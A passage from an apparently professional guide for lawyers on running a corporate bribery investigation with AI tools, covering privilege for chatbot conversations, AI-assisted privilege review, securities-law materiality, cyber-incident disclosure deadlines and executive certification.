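| *Tate v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court | A principal of a company with lawyers | Work product under Texas rules | Conversations protected, apart from some pages |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court | A defendant representing himself | New York's protection for litigation preparation | Court cancelled a subpoena to OpenAI |

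In *Warner*, an employment discrimination case, the employer demanded all documents and information about the plaintiff's use of AI tools in the lawsuit, according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*. She replied that she had used ChatGPT only to help draft text, as *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* recounts, and that the employer was not entitled to her thought process. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti agreed with her on the same day Rakoff ruled from the bench. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* quotes his view that AI programs are "tools, not persons". Typing into one therefore did not disclose anything to an opponent.

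In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, an employer wanted to know which AI tool a former manager who was suing it was using, because he appeared to have given the tool confidential company documents. Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) found that the federal civil rule protects material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. She accepted that chatbot providers collect data, but noted that nearly all electronic communication passes through other companies' systems and that people do not give up all privacy by using email. An opponent would be very unlikely to get the chatbot conversations without a court order. She still ordered the former manager to name the tool, because he had not shown how the name would reveal his thinking.

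*Tate* is closer to the equipment maker's position. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* points out that the person who used ChatGPT was neither a lawyer nor representing himself. Judge Grant Dorfman relied on a Texas rule that protects material prepared "by or for a party", and he read the withheld conversations in private before deciding. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that he ordered the plaintiff to hand over the pages that were not work product and to disclose all the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT.

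The plaintiffs in *Assini v Hayward* subpoenaed OpenAI for the defendant's prompts and uploads about the case and the answers he received. Justice Fischer (2026) found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive and cancelled the subpoena. She also warned the defendant that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation and referred him to the court's rules on AI use.

### How far the rulings conflict

The four civil cases concern work product, and none held that attorney-client privilege covered a conversation with AI. Work-product protection survives disclosure to most outsiders, so a court could follow all four and still agree with Rakoff on privilege. Foley & Lardner presents *Heppner* as a ruling that sharing material with AI waives work-product protection, but the opinion's footnote on waiver concerns privilege.

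Courts disagree mainly over whether a client's own preparation counts as work product when no lawyer asked for it. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls Judge Rakoff's rejection of work-product protection in *Heppner* surprising. The text of the federal civil rule favours the other courts because it covers documents prepared "by or for" a party, but that rule did not apply in *Heppner*, which was a criminal case.

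A company should be careful about relying on the civil cases. Three of the four litigants had no lawyer, and Dominguez Braswell gave weight to the fact that such a person must be both party and advocate. A corporation cannot use that argument in federal court, because it must appear through a lawyer. The equipment maker could also face prosecutors and a shareholder lawsuit over the same documents. If the prosecutors obtain an employee's chatbot conversations under the reasoning in *Heppner*, a later ruling for the company in the civil case would help it much less. The company should therefore plan for the stricter rule.

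A deeper disagreement concerns what a chatbot is. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends *Heppner* on the ground that a user who asks Claude about a legal defence is consulting someone else, much as if he had asked a knowledgeable friend. If Claude is only a tool, the user is closer to someone who writes notes for his lawyer in a word processor. Rakoff answered that using a word processor does not make anything privileged, which is true, but privileged notes keep their protection when typed in one. His stronger point is that Anthropic had reserved the right to use and disclose what Heppner typed.

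An enterprise account, which a company buys under a negotiated contract, may remove that objection, but it does not supply a lawyer or a legal purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* argues that non-lawyers' conversations would still fail on those two elements, however secure the service. This argument seems right for an employee who asks the company's assistant whether a payment is legal. It is less convincing for one who uses the assistant to write an email to the general counsel, because a confidential draft request for legal advice can be privileged.

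None of the five rulings comes from an appeals court, and none decides whether privilege covers staff who use an enterprise account on their lawyers' instructions. At the end of October, Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) still described the case law as narrow and largely from trial courts, and warned that enterprise terms do not create either protection. Baker Botts' *Are Your Conversations With Claude Discoverable?* (2026) took the same view in November.

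### In-house lawyers outside the United States

The equipment maker could follow US law and still lose protection abroad. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the European Court of Justice considered emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer that the European Commission had copied during a competition raid. The lawyer was a member of the Dutch bar, but the court held that an employee is too dependent on the employer to count as an independent lawyer. In the Commission's competition investigations, privilege covers only communications with outside lawyers who may practise in the European Economic Area, and only if they relate to the client's rights of defence. If the Commission suspected the distributor and the equipment maker of rigging hospital tenders, it could read the general counsel's prompts as well as her emails. National law governs most other European investigations, and the rules vary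 by country.

English law extends privilege to advice from in-house lawyers but defines the client more narrowly than US law does. Since *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003), legal advice privilege has covered only lawyers' communications with employees whom the company has authorised to seek or receive that advice. Most of the managers in *Upjohn* would probably not qualify. Litigation privilege can protect interviews with other employees if litigation is reasonably in prospect and is the main reason for the interviews. A company with staff in several countries should ask local lawyers before it puts all its staff interviews into one AI workspace.

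### Setting up the investigation

A lawyer should instruct the investigators before they create any documents. At the equipment maker, the general counsel would write a short memo stating that the company needs legal advice on the distributor payments, that it expects a possible prosecution, and that named people will use a named AI tool to help her give that advice. If she negotiated the distributor's contract, an outside lawyer should write the memo instead. The memo helps only if it is true. If compliance staff run the inquiry like any other and merely copy in a lawyer, a court may well treat the inquiry as ordinary business.

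The lawyer then chooses the tool. Dominguez Braswell's order in *Morgan* contains useful contract terms, although she wrote them to protect an opponent's confidential documents, not to create privilege. Under those terms, the provider may not store or use what the company types to train its models. It may share the material only if the service depends on it, and only under equally strict terms. It must delete the material on request, and the user must keep written proof of these protections. Gunderson Dettmer would also check whether the provider's staff can read conversations and whether the provider will warn the company if a government demands them. Only the investigation team should have access to the workspace, because wide circulation among employees also undermines confidentiality.

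These terms matter even more once a lawsuit begins and the company receives documents from its opponent. Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, describes a ruling that barred open AI tools for all discovery material in the case and required secure, closed ones. The consequences of breaking such an order are still unclear, but Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* lists sanctions and loss of protection among the possibilities.

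Investigators should keep the ordinary compliance record apart from the legal work. The alert and the analyst's first memo are probably unprotected, and moving them into a folder marked "privileged" would not change that. Investigators should separate their prompts in the same way. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) predicts that courts will more readily protect a lawyer's prompt that tests a legal theory than a routine factual lookup. An investigator might therefore list the payments in one session and help the lawyer assess a possible defence in another. She should write the prompts in both sessions as if a prosecutor will read them. According to Gunderson Dettmer, litigants have already quoted companies' AI conversations in court as evidence of what people knew and intended.

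A company that must preserve evidence has to keep privileged material too. Katten advises keeping relevant prompts, answers and account settings, and naming AI tools in the notice that tells employees not to delete anything. The duty covers conversations on a provider's servers if the user can log in and retrieve them. This can conflict with a contract under which the provider deletes everything after 30 days, but the company can resolve the conflict by first exporting a complete copy to its own restricted case file.

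The lawyer should also decide early whether the company will ever rely on the AI's output. In two copyright cases that Katten discusses, *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Concord v. Anthropic*, courts treated lawyers' prompts as protected opinions. But in each case, the party whose lawyers wrote the prompts had used some of the AI results in court filings, which waived protection for the related prompts. The equipment maker would run this risk if it told a court that AI had searched 50,000 emails and found no other suspicious distributor. An expert witness's use of AI can raise a similar problem. In a case against Shell that Baker Botts describes, an expert's team used AI to pick relevant documents out of thousands. A magistrate judge ordered disclosure of the prompts as part of the expert's method, but that order is on hold while the plaintiff challenges it.

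### Recording interviews

Gunderson Dettmer advises companies to switch off or tightly control AI note-takers in internal investigations, board meetings and conversations with lawyers. The simplest danger is that many note-takers email a summary to everyone on the calendar invitation, which could include a regional sales head's assistant or a manager who declined to attend.

A transcript may also have weaker protection than a lawyer's notes. A lawyer's choice of what to write down reveals what she considers important, and courts are very reluctant to order disclosure of that. A transcript records everything, so it reveals little about her thinking. Under the federal civil rule on work product, a witness can also ask for a copy of his own earlier statement, including a recording or a nearly word-for-word transcript. The company could still claim privilege over its lawyers' interview with the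 regional sales head, but if that claim failed, he could get the transcript without showing any special need.

Transcripts do have an advantage, because lawyers' notes can be wrong. If the sales head later denies saying he knew about the invoices, a recording would settle the matter. The lawyer running the investigation should therefore decide whether to record, rather than leave it to the meeting software's default settings. She will usually do better to turn off the AI note-taker, bring a colleague to take notes, and write the memo herself the same day. If she decides to record, she needs to check the local law on consent, use the approved tool, and keep the only copy in the case file.

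### Reviewing documents for privilege

Suppose that a year later, shareholders sue the equipment maker and demand its documents about the distributor. The equipment maker's lawyers must identify which relevant documents are privileged. They describe the documents they withhold in a privilege log, with enough detail for the other side to challenge each claim of privilege.

Privilege is harder for software to judge than relevance, and good results on relevance, such as those in the opioid study, do not carry over. An email that reads "I think we should end the contract" may be privileged if the general counsel sends it as legal advice, but not if she is giving a business opinion. Sending a copy to the distributor would normally destroy the privilege. To classify the email correctly, the software needs information about who each person was, whose side they were on and what role they had at the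 time.

There is little public evidence on how well AI performs privilege review. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes one lawyer's experience with a Relativity tool in an antitrust case with roughly 500,000 documents. A lawyer first spent almost two weeks working out whether each law firm, lawyer and outside party in the documents was aligned with the client, opposed to it or neutral. The tool then labelled each document and sorted it into categories. Some categories were meant for difficult documents, such as messages to or from a lawyer with no apparent legal advice, or documents full of legal terms but with no apparent lawyer.

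The lawyer estimates that the tool saved about 75% of the cost of having people read every document, but gives no figure for how many privileged documents it missed. The tool flags documents broadly to avoid misses, so people still had to check many of its labels. The lawyer found the categories very useful for deciding what to check first, but made little use of the tool's written reasons. Because Relativity charges for each document, the saving could shrink or disappear in a case that needs more human checking.

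AI can also draft the entries in the privilege log. A lawyer should read them before they go out, because a detailed description can reveal the advice. For example, "Email requesting legal advice about a distributor" describes an email without disclosing that it asked whether the March payment was a bribe. The software should also group copies of the same email thread, so that the company does not withhold one copy and hand over another.

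### How many privileged documents slip through

Suppose the equipment maker has 50,000 relevant documents, of which 2,000 are privileged, and its software has 95% recall and 50% precision.

| | Privileged | Not privileged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,900 | 1,900 | 3,800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 46,100 | 46,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 48,000 | 50,000 |

Lawyers read the 3,800 flagged documents and release the half that are not privileged. If nobody checks the unflagged documents, 100 privileged ones go to the other side.

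The lawyers might draw a random sample of 1,000 from the 46,200 unflagged documents. On average it would contain about two of the 100, but there is about an 11% chance it would contain none. Finding none would be consistent with nearly 140 missed documents. The sample would need about 1,360 documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Finding two privileged documents in the sample would not solve the problem either. It suggests that about 92 were missed in total, but the true number could plausibly be from 11 to 330. Removing the two would leave 98 of the 100 in the production.

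A targeted search does more to reduce the number of missed documents. Suppose that 3,000 of the unflagged documents contain a lawyer's name, a law firm's email address or a phrase such as "legal advice", and that these include 80 of the 100 misses. At one document a minute, lawyers could read all 3,000 in 50 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 50,000 documents. If they recognised all 80, 20 misses would remain and recall would rise to 99%.

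If the lawyers mistakenly release 5% of the 1,900 privileged documents that the software correctly flagged, they disclose another 95, almost as many as the software missed. The final check should therefore include documents that a person has cleared.

Disclosing one memo from outside counsel on the company's likely criminal exposure could do more harm than disclosing 99 routine emails about contract wording. Before anything leaves the company, a lawyer who knows the matter should list the few dozen most sensitive documents and search for every copy, draft and forwarded version of each.

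### When a privileged document goes out by mistake

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), an inadvertent disclosure in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency does not waive protection if the company took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. Under the official note to the rule, using advanced software to screen for privilege may count as a reasonable step, depending on the circumstances. A company that can produce its instructions to the software, its sample results and the corrections it made will have a far better argument than one that relied on the vendor's description of the product.

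If the equipment maker discovers during a federal lawsuit that it disclosed a privileged document by mistake, it notifies the other side. The recipients must then return, set aside or destroy the document, and may not use it until the court has resolved any dispute over the privilege claim. Delay can weaken that claim, since a company that waits three weeks will struggle to show that it acted promptly.

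Rule 502(d) gives stronger protection than Rule 502(b). A federal court can order that disclosure connected with a case it is hearing does not waive privilege, and the order also binds other federal and state courts. The company can ask for an order that applies whether or not its precautions were reasonable, which avoids a dispute over that question under Rule 502(b). The judge does not need the other side's consent. If the parties sign an agreement without a court order, it binds only them, and a shareholder who did not sign could still argue that the company had waived privilege.

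The equipment maker should ask for such an order at the start of the shareholder case. It can't get one while it is dealing only with prosecutors, because there is no case before a court, so documents it hands over at that stage need more careful review. The order may not help in foreign courts, and the shareholders' lawyers will still know what they have read, so having one doesn't justify cutting the human review and sending out 100 privileged documents.

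Rule 502(b) probably would not help when an employee pastes a lawyer's memo into a personal chatbot account, because that is not a disclosure in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency. The company would have to argue that the employee had no authority to give up its privilege. Heppner could not make that argument because he was the client himself. The company's position would be stronger if it had forbidden the practice and acted as soon as it found out.

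### Giving up privilege on purpose

The Supreme Court held in *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985) that the power to waive a company's privilege belongs to its management, normally its officers and directors. New managers can waive privilege over what their predecessors told the lawyers. The regional sales head therefore cannot stop the company from disclosing his interview, even if it incriminates him. If senior executives are under suspicion, independent directors should make the decision, because the executives could otherwise protect themselves by choosing which memos to disclose.

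The company may have good reasons to waive privilege. It may want to show that it asked lawyers about the commissions and followed their advice, and it cannot use that defence while withholding what the lawyers told it. It may also hope that a full account will persuade prosecutors not to charge it, although the Justice Department does not require a waiver for cooperation credit.

A company that gives privileged documents to the government usually cannot withhold them from other litigants. The telecommunications company Qwest gave federal investigators more than 220,000 pages of protected documents under agreements meant to keep them confidential. When shareholders sued and asked for the same pages, a federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that Qwest had to hand them over. Most other federal appeals courts also refuse to let a company waive privilege for the government alone. A deliberate waiver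 can also cover undisclosed communications on the same subject if fairness requires the court to consider them with the disclosed ones.

The decision therefore depends on how the company weighs a possible prosecution against later lawsuits, and on how bad the undisclosed documents are.

The company can often give prosecutors the facts without waiving privilege by handing over payment records, contracts and emails that existed before the lawyers became involved. It has to be more careful with summaries. In a 2017 case, a federal court in Florida found that lawyers had waived work-product protection for their interview notes by describing the interviews orally to the SEC. A language model with access to the whole case file could also cause a waiver by copying a lawyer's phrases from an interview memo into a chronology for prosecutors. The lawyers should give the model only the original business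 records for that task.

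## Deciding whether a matter is material

The equipment maker has to file its next quarterly report in five weeks, but its lawyers will need longer than that to find out what the distributor did with the money. The executives therefore have to decide with incomplete facts whether investors need to know about the payments, and the legal standard for that decision sets no numerical threshold.

### The test in US securities law

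The standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC, and the two companies asked shareholders to approve a deal between them without mentioning that National's president also chaired TSC's board. Under the Court's test, an omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, but it doesn't have to be one that would have changed the vote.

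A lower court had used a looser test, covering anything a shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court rejected that test because companies afraid of liability would bury shareholders in trivial information. The Court also declined to rule that the omission about National's president was clearly material, because shareholders already knew that National held a 34% stake in TSC and had nominated five of its ten directors. The importance of a fact therefore depends partly on what shareholders already know.

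In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to an event that might never happen. Basic denied three times that it was in merger talks, and later agreed to a merger. It argued that talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and held that the materiality of a possible merger depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. Talks about selling a small company can be material at an early stage, even though many such talks fail, because a sale is the most important thing that can happen to such a company. The Court did not decide whether to treat other uncertain events the same way, but lower courts have since widely done so.

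A company does not have to disclose every material fact immediately. The Court noted in *Basic* that silence is misleading only if the company has a duty to speak. The duty may arise because a quarterly report requires the information, because the company is selling shares, or because an earlier statement would mislead without it. If the equipment maker attributes its growth in the region to "strong demand" while it suspects bribery, that phrase could create a duty to say more.

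### Why courts and the SEC reject a numerical cut-off

In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), Matrixx wanted a clearer rule from the U.S. Supreme Court. According to the shareholders' complaint, the company made about 70% of its sales from Zicam, a cold remedy, and had received reports that users were losing their sense of smell. It forecast revenue growth of more than 50%, and later 80%, without mentioning the reports. It also warned that product liability claims could hurt the business, although two customers had already sued. When the press reported that a regulator was looking into the complaints, the share price fell 12%.

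The Court unanimously rejected Matrixx's argument that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* explains that medical experts and regulators often act on weaker evidence, so reasonable investors may do so too. A company has to consider the source, content and context of the reports. Statistical significance is still relevant, as Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* points out, and companies need not disclose every complaint. By the same reasoning, the equipment maker could not justify its silence just by showing that its monitoring system had given the payments a low score.

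Accountants have a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% in a financial statement is immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this as a first step but says that relying exclusively on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A small error can make a loss look like a profit. Managers who know the threshold can also keep each misstatement just below it, and the SEC's staff believe investors would want to know about that practice.

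The staff list nine qualitative factors that can make a small misstatement material. If the distributor's commissions were bribes, the equipment maker's accounts would show the correct amount but mislabel the payments as commissions. Correcting the label would not change pre-tax income, so a test based on profit alone would find almost no error.

| Factor | The distributor payments |
|---|---|
| Whether the item is an exact amount or an estimate | Exact, so imprecision is no excuse |
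| Whether the error hides a change in earnings or another trend | Not in earnings, but the label could hide weak demand in the region |
| Whether it hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts | Probably not |
| Whether it turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse | No |
| Whether it concerns an important part of the business | Yes, if management has told investors to expect growth there |
| Whether it affects compliance with regulation | Yes, if the payments were bribes |
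| Whether it affects compliance with loan terms or other contracts | Possibly, since many lenders require borrowers to obey anti-bribery law |
| Whether it increases managers' pay | Possibly, if it protected a bonus |
| Whether it conceals an unlawful transaction | Yes, if the payments were bribes |

The staff give the factors no weights and say the list is incomplete, so nobody can add up the rows to get an answer. The bulletin is a staff interpretation, not a binding rule. It concerns errors in financial statements, and the SEC (1999) cautioned that it is not definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts. The executives can use the list when they decide whether to tell investors about the investigation, but they still have to apply the total-mix test.

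A false record of the payments would be unlawful even if the payments were found to be immaterial. Listed companies must keep accounts that are accurate "in reasonable detail", regardless of materiality. An auditor who learns of an illegal act must make sure the audit committee knows about it, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.

### The expected loss

The $1.2 million in payments is 0.6% of the equipment maker's annual pre-tax income of $200 million. Investors would probably care more about the possible consequences. Suppose a bribery case would cost the company $60 million in penalties and legal fees, plus $30 million in lost profit for each of three years in which public hospitals refused to buy from it, for a total of $150 million. The expected loss is that total multiplied by the probability of such a case.

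| Probability of the $150 million loss | Expected loss | Share of annual pre-tax income |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7.5 million | 3.75% |
| 6.7% | $10 million | 5% |
| 30% | $45 million | 22.5% |

The lawyers might put the probability at 5% when they first see the alert, and at 30% once they have found the mismatched sales figures and the email about keeping invoices "general". The expected loss rises from $7.5 million to $45 million, although the payments have not changed. *Basic* requires a company to weigh probability against magnitude, but the Court set no level at which the result becomes material. It quoted an advisory committee's warning to the SEC that materiality cannot be turned into a numerical formula.

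Nobody can estimate the chance of a prosecution precisely enough for the executives to apply the 5% rule of thumb to the expected loss, because the matter would become material somewhere between a probability of 6% and one of 7%. An expected loss also hides differences that matter to investors. A 90% chance of losing $50 million and a 30% chance of losing $150 million both give an expected loss of $45 million, but only the larger loss would wipe out three-quarters of a year's profit.

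At 30%, the executives would struggle to argue that a reasonable investor would not care. At 5%, careful lawyers could disagree. Some might say that investors would want to know about a one-in-twenty chance of such a large loss. Others might reply that investors already expect some risk of bribery at a company that sells to foreign public hospitals, so a weak suspicion hardly changes the total mix of information. The company could not rely for long on a general warning about bribery in its annual report. As the evidence grows, that warning starts to resemble Matrixx's warning that it might be sued, made when customers had already sued.

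### Tests of AI on related judgements

There is little published research on how well language models judge materiality under securities law. The closest evidence comes from auditing. In *Testing Gen AI platforms* (2025), Helen Pierpoint of ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, asked three chatbots to plan an audit of an invented luxury retailer. Each gave a different materiality figure. Claude used 5% of pre-tax profit, while Copilot used 0.75% of revenue and justified it only vaguely. For the equipment maker, Claude's method would give $10 million and Copilot's would give $15 million.

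Pierpoint concluded that the differences show the need for human judgement, but they are weak evidence for it because auditors do not follow a single formula either. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, an analysis of data from the US audit regulator, found that the amounts auditors choose relate to income, revenue and assets, and that the importance of each varies with the client. Pierpoint also tested only one company, with models that are now out of date. The choice between the two methods makes no difference for the equipment maker, because the $1.2 million is far below both figures. The matter may still be material even though the amount is below them.

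*AuditFraudBench* (2026) is closer to the equipment maker's problem. It uses real company filings, corrected accounts and SEC enforcement cases to test whether models can distinguish management's explanation of its results from the real cause. Strong models had only limited success in combining the figures, the narrative and known patterns of fraud. Models released since June may do better. Still, if a model finds nothing wrong with the phrase "strong demand", the executives should not treat that as evidence of honesty.

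*Auditing Corporate Disclosures with the Assistance of Task-Specific Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey at a large audit firm in Germany. Staff said an AI tool made their work more effective, but less so for complex qualitative issues. The survey did not measure the tool's accuracy.

### From the facts to a decision

Once the matter reaches the disclosure committee (the managers who review what the company tells investors), the work usually has six steps.

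| Step | What AI can do | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gather facts | Link the payments to sales and collect the company's past statements about the region | Which facts are reliable and which are missing |
| Estimate the range of effects | Build scenarios, find comparable disclosures and test assumptions | Which assumptions are realistic |
| Consider qualitative factors | Search loan agreements, bonus plans and forecasts | How much each factor would matter to an investor |
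| Consult lawyers, auditors and the disclosure committee | Draft a memo and the best objections to it | What to do when the advisers disagree |
| Decide | Assemble the decision record | Whether the fact is material |
| Revisit | Watch for new facts and dates | Whether they change the answer |

AI may be most useful in reconstructing the total mix. A language model can read five years of reports, press releases and analyst calls and pick out every statement that the payments might make misleading. A lawyer working alone would probably search only the latest annual report.

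AI is also useful for testing assumptions. The estimated loss of $150 million would fall to $90 million if the hospitals stopped buying for one year instead of three, so the executives should spend more time on the likely length of the exclusion than on the exact fine. They would still have to decide what length is realistic, perhaps after talking to someone who knows how those hospitals have treated other suppliers.

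Comparable disclosures need more caution. A model that searches public filings for companies that investigated payments to distributors will mostly miss those that decided a similar matter was immaterial, so disclosure will look more common than it is. Similar wording is also a poor guide to how investors react. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) had a language model score the similarity of companies' SEC filings, then checked whether a takeover of one company moved the share prices of those it resembled. Across 30 takeovers, the correlation was 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study did not look at bribery, but a company that uses AI to pick its comparisons should be able to defend each one on the facts.

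Securities lawyers advise on whether the company has a duty to disclose, while auditors apply an accounting rule. Under that rule, a company records a loss if it is probable and the company can estimate it, and describes it in the notes if it is reasonably possible. If no authority has yet made a claim, the company generally has to describe the possible loss only if a claim is probable. The company would therefore not record a $45 million loss for a 30% chance of losing $150 million, and it might not have to describe the risk in a note, but investors might still need to know about it. The lawyers should also decide what the auditors may see, because sharing legal advice with auditors can waive privilege.

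Some companies will ask a second AI model to check the memo. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) cites research showing that models used as judges favour long, confident text that looks like a professional memo, whether or not the reasoning is sound. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model given only the output it was judging had a balanced accuracy of 0.565, where guessing would give 0.5. Some systems performed worse after acting on such a judge's criticisms. The equipment maker should therefore give the second model the contract, sales records and emails behind the memo, and have a person check any objection it raises.

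The chief executive and chief financial officer normally make the final decision on the committee's advice, unless the evidence implicates them. Both officers often have a motive to find a fact immaterial. In correspondence with the SEC, managers have argued that an error above 5% of earnings did not matter because earnings were unusually low that year. AI can check that claim against earlier years in seconds. The Supreme Court wrote in *TSC* that doubts about whether a fact is critical should be resolved in favour of the people the law protects, although it also warned against giving them too much trivial information. Until materiality is decided, the company should stop anyone who knows about the payments from trading its shares.

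The executives should decide in advance what would reopen the question. For the equipment maker, this could be a letter from a prosecutor, similar payments to a second distributor, or a plan to sell new shares. Software can monitor for these events and alert the committee the same day. A scheduled review before each quarterly report would catch changes that nobody thought to list.

### Cyber incidents and the four-day deadline

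US law sets no fixed number of days for deciding whether suspected bribery is material. For cyber incidents, the SEC (2023) added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which listed companies use to report major events between quarterly reports. A company must file the form within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material. If the equipment maker discovers on a Monday that intruders have copied patient data, and decides on Thursday that the theft is material, it must file by the following Wednesday.

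The company must decide whether the incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it, so it cannot gain time by putting off the decision. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk* notes that a company cannot delay its report because an investigation is continuing. The SEC considers it unreasonable to postpone a committee meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene. The main exception applies when the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

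Some companies and trade groups asked the SEC for a numerical trigger, such as losses above a set percentage of revenue. Software could have applied such a trigger in seconds. The SEC kept the materiality test and told companies to also consider qualitative effects, including harm to their reputation or customer relationships and the possibility of lawsuits.

A security tool might write "material incident" in its log minutes after an attack. Unless the company has given the tool authority to decide materiality, the four days probably do not start then, because the company has not decided anything. But the entry could later be evidence that the company waited too long. The tool should record facts, such as how many patient files the intruders copied, and send them straight to the people who will judge materiality.

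Companies often have to file before they know everything about an incident. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) explains that they must add missing details in an amendment within four business days of learning them. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a data vendor, cites River Financial, which filed under Item 1.05 in June 2026 and then amended its report three times. Upbound Group instead filed under Item 8.01, which is for voluntary reports. It described its incidents as "not material" on the facts it then had and promised to reassess them.

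Item 1.05 may not last. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins asked for comments on the cyber disclosure rules in January 2026, and in April the American Bankers Association and four other groups called for the repeal of Item 1.05, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026). In their joint letter, published by the securities industry group SIFMA (2026), the groups argue that the older disclosure rules are adequate. The SEC does not appear to have changed Item 1.05 as of early December 2026.

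Repeal would remove the four-day deadline, but companies would still have to judge materiality. The SEC is moving towards more of these judgements in other areas. Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes New Executive Comp Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes the agency's November proposal to replace many detailed rules on executive pay with a focus on what a reasonable investor needs.

### What executives certify

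The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer each to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. They also certify that the financial information fairly presents the company's position in all material respects.

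Besides certifying the report, the two officers accept responsibility for disclosure controls, the procedures that bring important information to them in time, and state that they have evaluated how well these controls work. If AI selects which matters reach the disclosure committee, it is part of those controls. Suppose the equipment maker's software passes on only matters above $10 million, or 5% of pre-tax income. The officers could honestly say that they had never heard of the distributor, but they would have certified a system that was almost certain to keep the payments from them.

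They must also tell the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud, "whether or not material", that involves management or other employees with a significant role in the company's internal controls over financial reporting. The regional sales head may have such a role, since he approves payments. If the investigation shows that he knowingly disguised bribes as commissions, the officers may have to report this even after concluding that investors do not need to know.

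A second certificate, required by another section of the same law, carries criminal penalties. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the law's requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful. Many companies ask regional managers to sign internal certificates first. AI can compare these with payment records and flag statements that the records contradict, such as the sales head's statement that he knows of no irregular payments. The two officers still have to read the evidence on serious matters, because their certificates concern what they know personally.

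### Double materiality in EU law

The European Union's sustainability reporting rules for large companies give "material" a wider meaning. Under double materiality, a company reports on a matter if either the matter significantly affects the company's finances or the company significantly affects people or the environment through it.

Suppose bribes had led a public hospital to buy ventilators that were unsuitable for newborn babies. The contract might be too small to matter to investors, but the harm to patients could be material under the EU rules. To assess harm, a company considers how grave it is, how many people it affects and how hard it would be to put right. For a possible harm to human rights, severity counts for more than likelihood, so a company can't dismiss a grave one just because it's unlikely.

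An AI tool asked only "Is this material?" may apply the wrong test or mix the two tests in one persuasive answer. The person asking should specify the law, the audience and the report. If the equipment maker's European business is large enough for the EU rules to apply, the company should assess the ventilator sales separately under each test, and may properly reach opposite conclusions.

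## Deciding how to remedy misconduct and whether to report it

Suppose the investigation finds that the distributor passed part of its $1.2 million in commissions to purchasing officials at public hospitals, and that the regional sales head knew. The equipment maker now has to remedy the misconduct. Some of that work is calculation, such as estimating how much each hospital overpaid, but much of the rest depends on what is fair to the people involved and how much the company is willing to tell the authorities.

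| Step | What AI can prepare | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm | Pending payments, open orders and similar arrangements elsewhere | What to halt, and who would suffer from the halt |
| Find the root cause | A timeline and several competing explanations | Which explanation the evidence supports, after interviews |
| Repair the control | Draft procedures and a trial run on past payments | How much delay to accept, and whether incentives must change |
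| Compensate those harmed | An estimate of each loss | Who counts as harmed, and how to measure the loss fairly |
| Discipline | The evidence on each person and the penalties in past cases | Who is to blame and what penalty is fair |
| Decide on self-disclosure | A comparison of each authority's rules and a draft report | Whether to report, to whom and when |
| Test the repair | Test invoices and a log of the results | Whether the tests resemble what a dishonest employee would try |
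| Close | Unfinished work, and the odds that a quiet period is luck | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

The steps overlap. Self-disclosure comes sixth in the table, but a company that waits until after disciplining people to consider it will probably be too late to get full credit.

To stop the harm, the company can freeze payments to the distributor within minutes. It is harder to decide whether to stop supplying hospitals through the distributor, because some of them may be waiting for ventilator parts. AI can list the open orders, but someone has to call the hospitals and ask which orders can wait. The company also has to save messages on personal phones and disappearing-message apps before the people involved delete them.

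### Finding the root cause

Prosecutors expect a company to analyse why misconduct happened and address the causes. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, issued in May 2025, listed this as the first element of remediation. Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* reports that the department's 2026 policy keeps the same remediation standards.

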